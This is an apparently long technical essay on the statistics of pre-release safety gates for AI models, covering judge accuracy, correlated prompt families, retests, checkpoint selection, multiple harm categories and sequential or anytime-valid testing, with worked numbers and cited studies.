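Checking the outputs that the judge flags does not find the harmful ones it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-service transactions that caught only about a fifth of defect patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects. No correction formula can recover a harm rate from zero flags, so people also have to read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed.

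Such a sample quickly exposes a judge that misses common harms, but it is poor at measuring misses of rare ones. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed answers, which in the terms used here is

harmful share of unflagged outputs = p × (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − share flagged)

If a model is at the rejectable rate and the judge has a TPR of 90%, about one in 2,000 unflagged outputs is harmful. A random sample of 500 unflagged outputs would then contain no harmful ones 78% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no harmful outputs in 500 shows only that the harmful share of unflagged outputs is below about 0.6%, which is higher than the rejectable rate itself.

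The estimate stays imprecise even when the sample contains misses. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bug reports, used a similar check on its initial filter. Reviewers confirmed 264 relevant reports among those the filter had kept and found four more in a sample of 600 it had excluded. Scaling up to all the excluded reports gives about 45 missed, so the filter caught about 85% of the relevant ones. But with only four misses in the sample, the true share could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. The miss rate in that sample was one in 150. If the true rate were one in 2,000, most samples of 600 would contain no misses.

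To show with 95% confidence that a judge's TPR is at least 90%, a laboratory must test it on at least 29 harmful outputs, and the judge must catch all 29 if the laboratory uses only that many. The laboratory cannot pick them from the outputs the judge flagged, since the judge has already caught those. If the model's harmful-output rate is 0.5%, people would have to read about 5,800 randomly chosen outputs to find 29 harmful ones, or about 29,000 if the rate is 0.1%. Harmful outputs from red-teaming or older models are easier to collect, but they may be easier or harder for the judge to recognise than the new model's.

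For a test the size of the running plan, the simplest solution is to have people label every output. At three minutes each, 1,900 outputs take 95 hours. For larger tests, a laboratory can assume a cautious minimum TPR. If it is confident only that the judge catches at least 60% of harms, it should lower the rejectable rate to 0.3% and keep the acceptable rate at 0.1%. The plan then requires about 5,230 trials and allows at most nine confirmed harms. If the judge caught all of six randomly chosen harmful outputs, that would support the 60% figure with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% chance that the figure is too high adds to the consumer's risk, so a laboratory that has promised 5% overall must make both the check of the judge and the sampling plan stricter.

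## When outputs are correlated

The binomial calculation behind the running plan assumes independent trials, meaning that one harmful output does not change the probability of another on the next trial. This assumption holds if the laboratory draws each prompt independently from its input source and has the model answer it once, even though the same weights produce every output and some prompts are far riskier than others.

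### What does not break the plan

Suppose 1% of the prompts in a source lead to a harmful output half the time, and the other 99% never do. A randomly drawn prompt yields a harmful output with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The next prompt has the same probability regardless of the first result, because the laboratory again draws from the whole source. The harmful count in 1,900 such trials therefore follows the same binomial distribution as if every prompt had a 0.5% risk. The running plan, which allows four harmful outputs, passes the model 4.0% of the time in both cases.

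Similarly, sharing the same weights does not make outputs correlated. The weights fix the harmful-output rate p, just as a bent coin's shape fixes its chance of landing heads, and tosses of a bent coin are still independent.

Trials can be correlated when the laboratory collects them in groups, called prompt families. It might sample five answers to each prompt, fill one template with different details, paraphrase the same request ten times, or score every turn of a conversation separately. Real traffic can also be grouped: drawing 1,900 messages at random from a large log gives independent trials, but drawing 190 users and taking ten messages from each does not. Researchers sometimes account for the correlation by treating the family as the unit of analysis. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead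 of individual paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty.

### Measuring the correlation

Let r be the harmful-output rate within one family, so that p is the average of r over all families. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define the intra-family correlation as

ρ = variance of r ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

ρ is 0 if every family has the same harmful-output rate, and 1 if each family either always or never produces harmful outputs. In the example above, sampling several answers to each prompt would give a ρ of about 0.5.

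When harms are rare, even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 means strong clustering. If one output in a family is harmful, the chance that another is also harmful is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. With p at 0.5% and ρ at 0.1, that chance is 10.5%, about 21 times the ordinary rate.

A correlation of ρ between outputs in the same family of size m multiplies the variance of the harmful count by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For families of ten with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing the sample size n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would estimate the harmful-output rate equally precisely.

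A gate depends on the probability of passing, though, and the variance alone does not determine it. The usual model is the beta-binomial. Each family's rate r comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the outputs within the family are then independent with that rate. The curve has two parameters, a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The probability that all m outputs in a family are harmless is

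P(clean family) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Suppose a test has 600 trials, made up of 60 families of ten, and allows no harmful outputs. If the model is at the rejectable rate of 0.5% and ρ = 0.1, then a is 0.045, b is 8.955, and a family has a 96.56% chance of containing no harmful outputs. The model passes if this is true of all 60 families, which has probability 0.9656⁶⁰, or about 12%. The last column of the table shows the result of a common shortcut, which is to put the effective sample size into the binomial formula.

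| ρ | Chance that the bad model passes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 58% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% |

At ρ = 1, the other nine outputs in a family repeat the first, and the laboratory has really run 60 trials.

Kaur calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and the beta-binomial the principled route. They give different results because the chance of a clean result depends on how many families are expected to contain any harm. At ρ = 0.1, a family that contains harm has 1.45 harmful outputs on average, so the three harmful outputs expected in the test come from about two families. The shortcut divides three by the design effect, 1.9, which gives 1.6. The design effect is larger than 1.45 because it gives more weight to the families with the most harmful outputs.

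The beta curve is an assumption, and the families' harm rates could follow a differently shaped curve with the same p and ρ. In this example, the chance of passing at ρ = 0.1 could be anywhere from 6.5% to 14% depending on the shape, which is always below the shortcut's 20%. It is lowest if a very few families always produce harm and the rest share a low rate, and highest if about 5% of families have a rate near 10% and the rest never produce harm.

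### The effect on the running plan

For a plan that allows some harmful outputs, the negative binomial distribution is a convenient approximation. It resembles the Poisson but has an adjustable variance. Write D for the design effect and k for np/(D − 1). Then

P(0) = D⁻ᵏ, and P(d + 1) = P(d) × (k + d)/(d + 1) × (D − 1)/D

Suppose the 1,900 trials are 190 families of ten with ρ = 0.1, so that D is 1.9. A model at the rejectable rate yields 9.5 harmful outputs on average. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 harmful outputs are 0.11%, 0.57%, 1.56%, 3.10% and 4.97%, which sum to a consumer's risk of 10.3%. The same calculation at the acceptable rate of 0.1% gives a producer's risk of 9.6%. With independent trials the two risks were 4.0% and 4.4%, so both have more than doubled. The full beta-binomial calculation gives 10.5% and 9.8%.

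Clustering hurts both the laboratory and the public because it makes the count of harmful outputs more variable. A bad model can pass because the test happened to miss its worst families, and a good model can fail because one family happened to supply five harmful outputs. At ρ = 1, the consumer's risk would be 39% and the producer's risk 17%. With c = 0, however, clustering always makes both good and bad models more likely to pass, which benefits the laboratory and harms only the public.

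### Why more families help and more outputs soon stop helping

With F families of m outputs each, the variance of the observed rate is

p(1 − p) × [ρ/F + (1 − ρ)/(F × m)]

Taking more outputs from each family reduces only the second term. The first term depends only on the number of families, so a single family provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent trials, however many outputs it contributes.

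| Outputs per family | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reaches the same conclusion for ordinary benchmarks. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it six times cuts it by five ninths. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers as if each were a separate question, and against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to reduce noise. A lower temperature can change the average score. It can also turn noise that repeated answers would average out into differences between questions, which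 repeated answers don't reduce.

To bring the 600-trial test's consumer's risk back to 5% at ρ = 0.1, the laboratory could use 86 families of ten (860 trials) or take 18 outputs from each of the original 60 families (1,080 trials). At ρ = 0.5, it would need 205 families of ten, or about 12,000 outputs from each of the original 60.

### How strongly AI outputs cluster

According to Kaur, the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, describes a test on 328 held-out prompts with five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting prompts rather than responses, the rate is 4 out of 328, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

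Users receive individual responses, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, the rate per response was 0.24%, and if all five responses to each were harmful, it was 1.2%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 therefore gives the lowest possible rate. The card did say that about half the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which would be very unlikely if responses were independent.

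Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's compliance with a harmful prompt changes between repeated answers. Four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, each under four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts. Across the five seeds at a fixed temperature, it changed for 13–24% of prompts at temperature 1.0 and 5–12% at temperature zero.

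Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, one Qwen model gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the prompts, yet the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of them. Using three labels also inflates the share of prompts that changed label, which averaged 25% over the four models. That share falls to 18% if partial compliance counts as harmful and to 11% if it counts as a refusal. The models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for frontier models.

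For a release gate, the more important finding may be that most prompts never changed label. Repeated answers to the same prompt therefore agree far more often than independent trials would, but not always, so ρ lies between the extremes. The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, no single label covered at least 80% of the answers, but all 15 prompts about self-harm had a label that did.

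Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the prompt's majority label only 92.5% of the time. This advice is sensible for classifying individual prompts but poor for a gate on the average rate. For such a gate, a single answer is an unbiased draw even from an unstable prompt, and the laboratory would learn more by using the extra samples on new prompts. Repeated answers are more useful for estimating the risk of particular queries, which is one of the methods for very rare harms.

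Estimates of ρ from other evaluations vary widely, depending mostly on what the members of a family share. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59–0.95 between repeated runs on a coding benchmark. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individuals, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Even at that lower correlation, with 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 outputs were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, questions generated from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. The benchmark was therefore equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and the correct confidence interval was about six times as wide as one that ignored the correlation.

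When the items in a family are less alike, ρ is lower and each additional item inflates the variance less. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from one software repository. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 51% of the time instead of the nominal 95%. Miller reports that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a benchmark of 250 questions, each in ten languages, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

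Correcting the interval afterwards works badly when there are few families. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that intervals based on the normal distribution fail on small clustered tests even with the standard correction, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters does better.

Most of these figures come from outcomes far more common than one harmful output per thousand trials, so a laboratory should not simply copy them. They still suggest that assuming ρ = 0 for paraphrases or repeated answers would be reckless.

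The judge can also introduce correlation. If its instructions cause it to misread a certain kind of refusal, the mistake affects every family in the test, and more trials do not average it out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and found that differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score. Asking one judge repeatedly does not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The design effect for prompt families does not cover this error, so the laboratory still has to check its judge against human labels.

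### How public health surveys solved the problem

Health agencies have used acceptance sampling since the 1980s, under the name lot quality assurance sampling. The "lot" is a district, a "defect" might be an unvaccinated child, and a district that fails receives extra help. With a simple random sample, surveyors might have to visit dozens of scattered villages, so agencies prefer to visit a few villages and survey several households in each. This reduces travel, but results from households in the same village tend to be correlated.

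Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, used the beta-binomial to design such plans. Their example concerns community health workers in Rwanda, who record the number of young children in each household. An area should pass if 5% of the records are wrong and fail if 25% are, with both risks at most 10%. Without clustering, 20 households are enough. With ρ = 0.1 between households served by the same worker, the options include:

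| Workers | Households per worker | Total households | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 16 |

The best plan depends on costs. If each worker added to the sample costs $500 and each household $10, the plan with three workers is cheapest, at $1,950. If the costs are $300 and $50, the plans with four and five workers tie at $3,000. An AI laboratory faces the same trade-off when an expert has to write each new scenario but further outputs from the same scenario cost almost nothing.

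Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues also give a minimum number of families, equal to ρ times the sample size that would suffice without clustering. With fewer families, no number of outputs per family can meet both risk limits. For the two rates in the running example, the minimum is 0.1 × 1,829, or 183 families. The 190 families considered above are just over this minimum. By the design-effect approximation, restoring the original protection would require about 230 outputs from each family, or roughly 44,000 in total.

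A wrong guess about ρ also affects plans with more families less. If ρ in the Rwandan example is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the consumer's risk rises to about 14% for the plan with four workers. It is about 11% for the plan with nine workers and three households each, even though that plan uses fewer households.

Field surveys have used similar designs. *Intervene before leaving* describes a plan for a 2009 vaccination campaign in Sierra Leone, with five clusters of ten people per district. Raising the assumed standard deviation of coverage between clusters from zero to ten percentage points increased one misclassification risk from 4% to 8% and the other from 12% to 19%. *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* reports that surveyors in Niger the following year used ten clusters of ten and accepted a district with up to 16 unvaccinated people, which kept the risks to at most 4% and 8%. *Two-stage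 lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* adds an imperfect diagnostic test to the beta-binomial model. A laboratory could combine prompt families with its judge's error rates in the same way.

Hund and colleagues compared three methods of designing clustered plans and found that the assumed shape of the distribution made little difference at the rates they studied. When the rates were close to 0, as they are for rare harms, or close to 1, it mattered whether the designer held ρ constant or held the spread of the family rates constant. In two sets of vaccination surveys, neither was constant.

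The acceptable and rejectable rates in a release gate are both very close to 0. If ρ is 0.1 at the rejectable rate, and a good model's family rates are as spread out as a bad model's, ρ is about 0.5 at the acceptable rate. The producer's risk of the running plan would then be about 17%, not 10%. A laboratory should therefore try several values of ρ at each rate before choosing a plan.

### Redesigning the plan

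The simplest redesign takes one output from each family, which makes the trials independent and removes ρ from the calculation. Some health surveys do this by visiting one household per cluster. For replayed user conversations, this adds almost no work, because the laboratory can draw a new prompt as easily as it can repeat one. If the turns within a conversation are correlated, the laboratory can count the whole conversation as one trial, as it would an attack campaign.

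If new families are expensive, the laboratory can repeat the earlier search for n and c, replacing the binomial with the beta-binomial or negative binomial. For families of ten with ρ = 0.1, a suitable plan is to test 350 families, or 3,500 trials, and accept the model if at most eight outputs are harmful. The producer's risk is about 4.7% and the consumer's risk about 4.1%.

Multiplying the original plan by the design effect comes close, but the number of harmful outputs allowed may not be whole. The smallest plan that assumes independent outputs, 1,829 trials with four harmful outputs allowed, becomes 3,475 trials with 7.6 allowed. Rounding down to seven would raise the producer's risk to about 7.5%. Hund and colleagues note the same weakness in the method based on effective sample sizes.

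A laboratory that cannot justify a value of ρ can count failing families instead of harmful outputs. A family is at least as likely to contain a harmful output as a single output is to be harmful. With 1,900 independently drawn families and at most four failures allowed, the consumer's risk is therefore at most 4.0% for any ρ. But larger families make the plan reject good models more often, because each extra output is another chance for the family to fail.

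The laboratory should publish the number of families, the outputs per family and its value of ρ with its result. Kaur recommends reporting two upper limits, the exact limit, which treats the trials as independent, and a limit from a model that allows for clustering. Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula is a mistake because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

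### Estimating ρ from few failures

Hund and colleagues give an estimator that needs only summary figures. If s² is the variance of the observed family rates and p̂ is the overall rate, then

estimated ρ = [m × s² − p̂(1 − p̂)] ÷ [(m − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)]

Suppose a pilot run of 190 families of ten finds eight harmful outputs: three in one family, two in another, and one in each of three more. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.11. If the first family had produced one harmful output instead of three, the estimate would be about 0.03, so one family's results can determine whether clustering looks serious or negligible.

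The task is much easier when outcomes are common. Qiu suggests running a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, or using earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. On the programming benchmark, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict, with a median error of 1%, how much a typical system's score would vary if the tasks came from only two repositories. The pilot and the final test must not share sources, because variants of the same original question in both would make the prediction look more accurate than it is.

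Correlation is much harder to estimate when the outcome is rare. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues simulated surveys with four workers, nine households each, a 5% error rate and a true ρ of 0.1. In 27% of the surveys there were no errors, so ρ could not be estimated. In the rest, the average estimate was only 0.036, low enough to make a plan look safer than it was. Estimating ρ is even harder in a release test of a good model, because harmful outputs are rarer still. With 190 families of ten, ρ = 0.1 and a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, about 26% of tests would contain no harmful output and another 25% exactly one, so about half of all tests would give no information about whether harmful outputs occur together.

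When a test finds a few failures, the laboratory can use them to estimate ρ, which at low rates is roughly the chance that a second output from a failing family is also harmful. If four prompts out of 1,900 each produced a harmful output, the laboratory could sample 50 new answers to each and calculate the harmful share, leaving out the original four outputs. An average of 30% would put ρ for repeated answers at about 0.3. This would take only 200 extra outputs, but the estimate would rest on four prompts. It would also not apply to paraphrases, for which the laboratory would have to write and test new versions of the failing prompts.

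If the test finds no harmful outputs, the laboratory has no failures to rerun. It can borrow a value of ρ from an earlier model that failed more often, or from a milder class of harm, but Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. The borrowed value should be high, because underestimating ρ raises the consumer's risk, while overestimating it requires extra trials.

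## Retests, several harm categories and early stopping

A plan's two risks apply to one test of one fixed model, with the number of trials chosen beforehand. In practice, a laboratory may retrain a model that failed and test it again, pick the best of several versions, run a separate gate for each kind of harm, or look at the results as they come in. All of these change the risks, often by more than expected.

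### Testing again until the model passes

A model at the rejectable rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of passing the running example plan (1,900 trials, at most four harmful outputs). If it takes the test five times independently, it fails all five with probability 0.96⁵, or 82%, so it has about an 18% chance of passing at least once.

| True harmful-output rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five |
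|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 48.5% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 32.7% | 86% |
| 0.4% | 12.4% | 48% |
| 0.5% (rejectable) | 4.0% | 18% |

The arithmetic is the same if the laboratory retrains the model between tests without lowering its harmful-output rate. If retraining does lower the rate, the model's higher chance of passing is justified, but a single pass doesn't show whether the laboratory fixed the model or got lucky.

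If the model has not changed since the first test, the harmful outputs from that test still count as evidence. Suppose it produces ten harmful outputs in the first test and four in the second. It passes the second test, but the two tests combined have 14 harmful outputs in 3,800 trials, which gives an upper 95% limit of 0.58%, above the rejectable rate.

A laboratory can still allow retests if it fixes their number in advance and divides the consumer's risk among all the attempts. For up to five attempts, each on fresh inputs, it could limit the consumer's risk to 1% per attempt. Each attempt would then need about 2,910 trials, and the model would pass with at most six harmful outputs. For one retest of an unchanged model, the laboratory could use two tests of about 1,445 trials each and pass the model if either test produces at most two harmful outputs. A bad model would then pass 4.9% of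 the time, and a good model would fail 3.1% of the time.

### Reusing the same prompts

Testing a retrained model on the same prompts as its predecessor is much worse than drawing new ones. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts lead to a harmful output half the time. If the laboratory responds to each failed test only by training the model to refuse the particular prompts that produced harm, the true rate stays at almost exactly 0.5%, because those prompts are a negligible share of the source. But after the first failure, about half of the risky prompts in the test set become harmless, so the model passes a second test on the same set about 49% of the time. If it fails again and is retrained in the same way, it passes the third test about 91% of the time. Its chance of passing within three tests is 95%, compared with 12% if the laboratory draws new prompts each time.

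This can happen even if the laboratory never trains on the test prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the people building the next model. It recommends keeping several test sets and using each old one only for development. According to another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the worst-case error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models if they are all fixed in advance. But if each model depends on earlier results, the guarantee on this error can disappear once there are as many models as test items.

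In practice, reusing a test set has sometimes done little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. This is less reassuring for a release gate than for a ranking, because a gate depends on the absolute rate, and accuracy generally fell on the new sets, whatever the cause. A gate's result can also depend on five prompts, which are easy to patch.

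*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a way to reuse test data safely by limiting what each answer reveals about the data. According to the paper, the only safe approach known before then was to collect fresh data whenever a new analysis depended on earlier results. Fresh data is still the simpler option for a gate that has to distinguish four harmful outputs from five.

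### Picking the best checkpoint

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. Choosing the one with the best test result has the same effect as retesting. If five checkpoints are all at the rejectable rate and their results are independent, the best one passes the running plan 18% of the time. With 20 checkpoints, the figure is 56%. The best of five would have about six harmful outputs on average, so its measured rate would be 0.32% when its real rate is 0.5%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. If their results were identical, the risk would stay at 4%.

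This is common in machine learning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that the official example for PyTorch, a popular software library, evaluates the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of the language model RoBERTa chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on the same data they used to report results. A laboratory can avoid the problem by choosing its checkpoint with development data and running the gate only on that checkpoint, with inputs that were not used to choose it.

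### Several gates at once

Separate gates for separate harms make good models more likely to fail. If ten independent categories each have a producer's risk of 4.4%, a model at the acceptable rate in all of them fails at least one gate with probability 1 − 0.956¹⁰, about 36%.

Adding categories doesn't increase the consumer's risk, because a model has to pass every gate. A model at the rejectable rate in one category passes that gate 4% of the time. If it is at the acceptable rate in the other nine, it passes all ten gates 2.7% of the time.

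The laboratory has a few ways to bring the 36% down:

- **Larger samples.** With about 2,890 trials per category and at most eight harmful outputs, a good model fails somewhere about 3% of the time, and the consumer's risk stays at 5% in each category. This takes 28,900 trials in all, compared with 19,000.
- **Unequal risks.** Keeping 1,900 trials and allowing six harmful outputs also cuts the overall producer's risk to about 3%, but raises the consumer's risk to 16% per category. That might be tolerable for mild harms if the graver severity classes keep strict limits.
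- **One planned retest.** The laboratory runs about 2,050 trials per category, allows four harmful outputs, and repeats any failed category once on fresh inputs. The consumer's risk over both attempts is 4.9% per category, and a good model fails overall about 3% of the time. For a good model this takes about 21,700 trials on average, a quarter fewer than the larger samples.

The last option works only if the model stays the same between attempts. If the laboratory retrains the model to fix one category, it has to run all ten gates again, because retraining may have made another category worse. A bad category may also have passed the first time by luck.

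### Looking at the results early

A test can stop early without changing the result once the model has failed, which under the running plan happens at the fifth harmful output. Stopping there reduces the average test length for a model at the rejectable rate to about 990 trials.

Stopping early to pass a model raises the chance of passing a bad one. Suppose a laboratory recalculates the upper 95% limit after every trial and stops as soon as the limit falls below 0.5%. The model can then pass at any of the minimum sample sizes calculated earlier, from 598 trials with no harmful outputs to 1,829 with at most four. A bad model has a 5% chance of passing each check on its own, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of them, and that figure would keep rising if the laboratory went on testing.

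Extending a test after a near miss also raises the consumer's risk. A laboratory that finds five harmful outputs in 1,900 trials might want to run another 200, since the plan (2,100, 5) is also valid. A laboratory willing to do this has a consumer's risk of 5.8%, even though each plan alone stays below 5%. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) therefore requires inspectors to choose the type of plan before they start and forbids switching partway.

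### Double sampling

A double-sampling plan allows for one planned look. For the running rates, a suitable plan is:

1. Run 1,100 trials.
2. Pass the model if at most one output is harmful, and fail it if four or more are.
3. If two or three are harmful, run another 1,100 trials, and pass the model if the total is at most five.

The consumer's risk is 4.9% and the producer's risk is 3.8%. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the average number of trials as the size of the first sample plus the size of the second multiplied by the probability of needing it. For this plan, the average is about 1,400 trials for a model at the acceptable rate and 1,290 for one at the rejectable rate. The plan uses trials more efficiently than the retest rule above because it keeps the first sample's count instead of starting again.

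### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every trial. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, here a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 0.5%. After n trials with d harmful outputs, the likelihood ratio is

(p2/p1)ᵈ × ((1 − p2)/(1 − p1))ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Each harmful output multiplies this ratio by 5, and each harmless one reduces it by about 0.4%. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, gives the usual limits. The model fails when the ratio reaches (1 − consumer's risk) ÷ producer's risk, and passes when it falls to consumer's risk ÷ (1 − producer's risk). With both risks at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

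Taking logarithms turns the limits into two parallel lines:

- Fail if d ≥ 1.825 + 0.002487 × n
- Pass if d ≤ −1.825 + 0.002487 × n

Between the lines, the laboratory continues testing.

| Harmful outputs so far | Fail if reached by trial | Pass if no more by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 734 |
| 1 | – | 1,137 |
| 2 | 70 | 1,539 |
| 3 | 472 | 1,941 |
| 4 | 874 | 2,343 |
| 5 | 1,276 | 2,745 |

The next table compares the average number of trials. The single plan is (1,900, 4), stopped at the fifth harmful output.

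| True rate | Single | Double | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 1,100 | 734 |
| 0.1% | 1,880 | 1,400 | 1,150 |
| 0.25% | 1,600 | 1,610 | 1,590 |
| 0.5% | 990 | 1,290 | 800 |

The sequential test saves about 40% of the trials for a model at the acceptable rate and almost nothing for one halfway between passing and failing. ISO puts the maximum saving for very good lots at 85%, compared with 37% for double sampling.

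Published average trial counts can be too low when harms are rare. University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* gives averages that match Wald's approximation, which ignores how far a single harmful output can push the count past the fail line. For the rates in the running example, that approximation would give 1,105 and 653 trials instead of 1,150 and 800. The limits are also approximate, so the exact risks here are about 2.9% for the producer and 5.1% for the consumer, and the consumer's risk is slightly above its target. Changing the passing limit from 1/19 to 1/20 corrects this and delays each pass by only 13 trials.

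ISO also warns that a classical sequential test has no maximum length. At a true rate of 0.25%, nearly a third of tests would still be undecided after 1,900 trials. The laboratory should therefore set a maximum number of trials beforehand. If it counts a test still undecided at that point as a failure, the maximum cannot increase the consumer's risk, but does increase the producer's.

ISO recommends sequential plans only when inspecting each item is expensive compared with the overheads. A laboratory can generate 1,900 short responses in parallel, so it would save little by generating them one at a time. But it could save many hours of labelling by having people label the responses in random order until there are enough results to pass or fail the model. The savings would be greatest where each trial is a long agent task or an expert's attack campaign.

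### Bounds that hold whenever testing stops

Statisticians call a test anytime valid if its error limit holds however the tester decides when to stop. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain how to build such tests from bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis under test. If that hypothesis is true and the bets are then fair or unfavourable, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

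In the running example, the laboratory starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is at the rejectable rate of 0.5%. Each harmless output multiplies its money by 0.999/0.995, and each harmful one divides it by 5. At a true rate of 0.5% the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair, and at higher rates the laboratory loses money on average. It can check its total after every trial and pass the model once it has 20 units, which takes 747 trials if no output is harmful. This is the passing side of Wald's test with the corrected limit, and the 5% consumer's risk holds even if the laboratory sets no failing line.

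For rare harms, the choice of bound greatly affects how many trials are needed. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound to decide whether a model's failure rate on a given prompt is acceptable. After n samples, its margin of error at 95% confidence is √(ln(40 × log₂(2n)) ÷ 2n), which does not shrink when failures are few. A laboratory using this margin would need about 132,000 failure-free trials to show a rate below 0.5%, instead of 747.

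Zhou and colleagues' method tests whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, and uses a judge to choose which answers people should label. The usual allocation concentrates on answers the judge is unsure about, so people rarely check the ones it is confident about. If a check finds that the judge was wrong about one of those, that single error gets a very large weight in the estimate, and the tester must keep every bet small in case this happens. In their simulations, the usual allocation needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design sets a minimum checking rate for each answer, based on how much worse that answer could be than the judge predicts.

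### Bounding failures nobody has seen

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the betting approach to bound a different quantity, the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be from a new species.

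This probability can only fall as testing reveals more kinds of failure. In the early sessions many failures are new, so a tester who bets from the start that new ones are rare may lose heavily. The method therefore divides its stake among bets that start at different times. With 95% confidence, the resulting upper limit stays above the true probability throughout the test, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop when it is low enough.

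Li and colleagues tried this on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. In their test set of 4,961 sessions, a language-model judge found concrete failures in 738 (about 15%), which they grouped into 538 kinds. They then simulated 1,000 tests by drawing sessions at random with replacement. Because they knew the whole population, they could compare the limit with the true chance of a new kind of failure. In 97.3% of the tests, the true chance stayed within the limit throughout the first 3,000 sessions. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%.

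A cheaper judge agreed with the reference labels 82% of the time. Using this judge and correcting for its errors, the researchers needed 896 reference labels instead of 3,045, but the test lengthened to 8,943 sessions. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the experiment is a better test of the statistics than of how well the method would find real failures.

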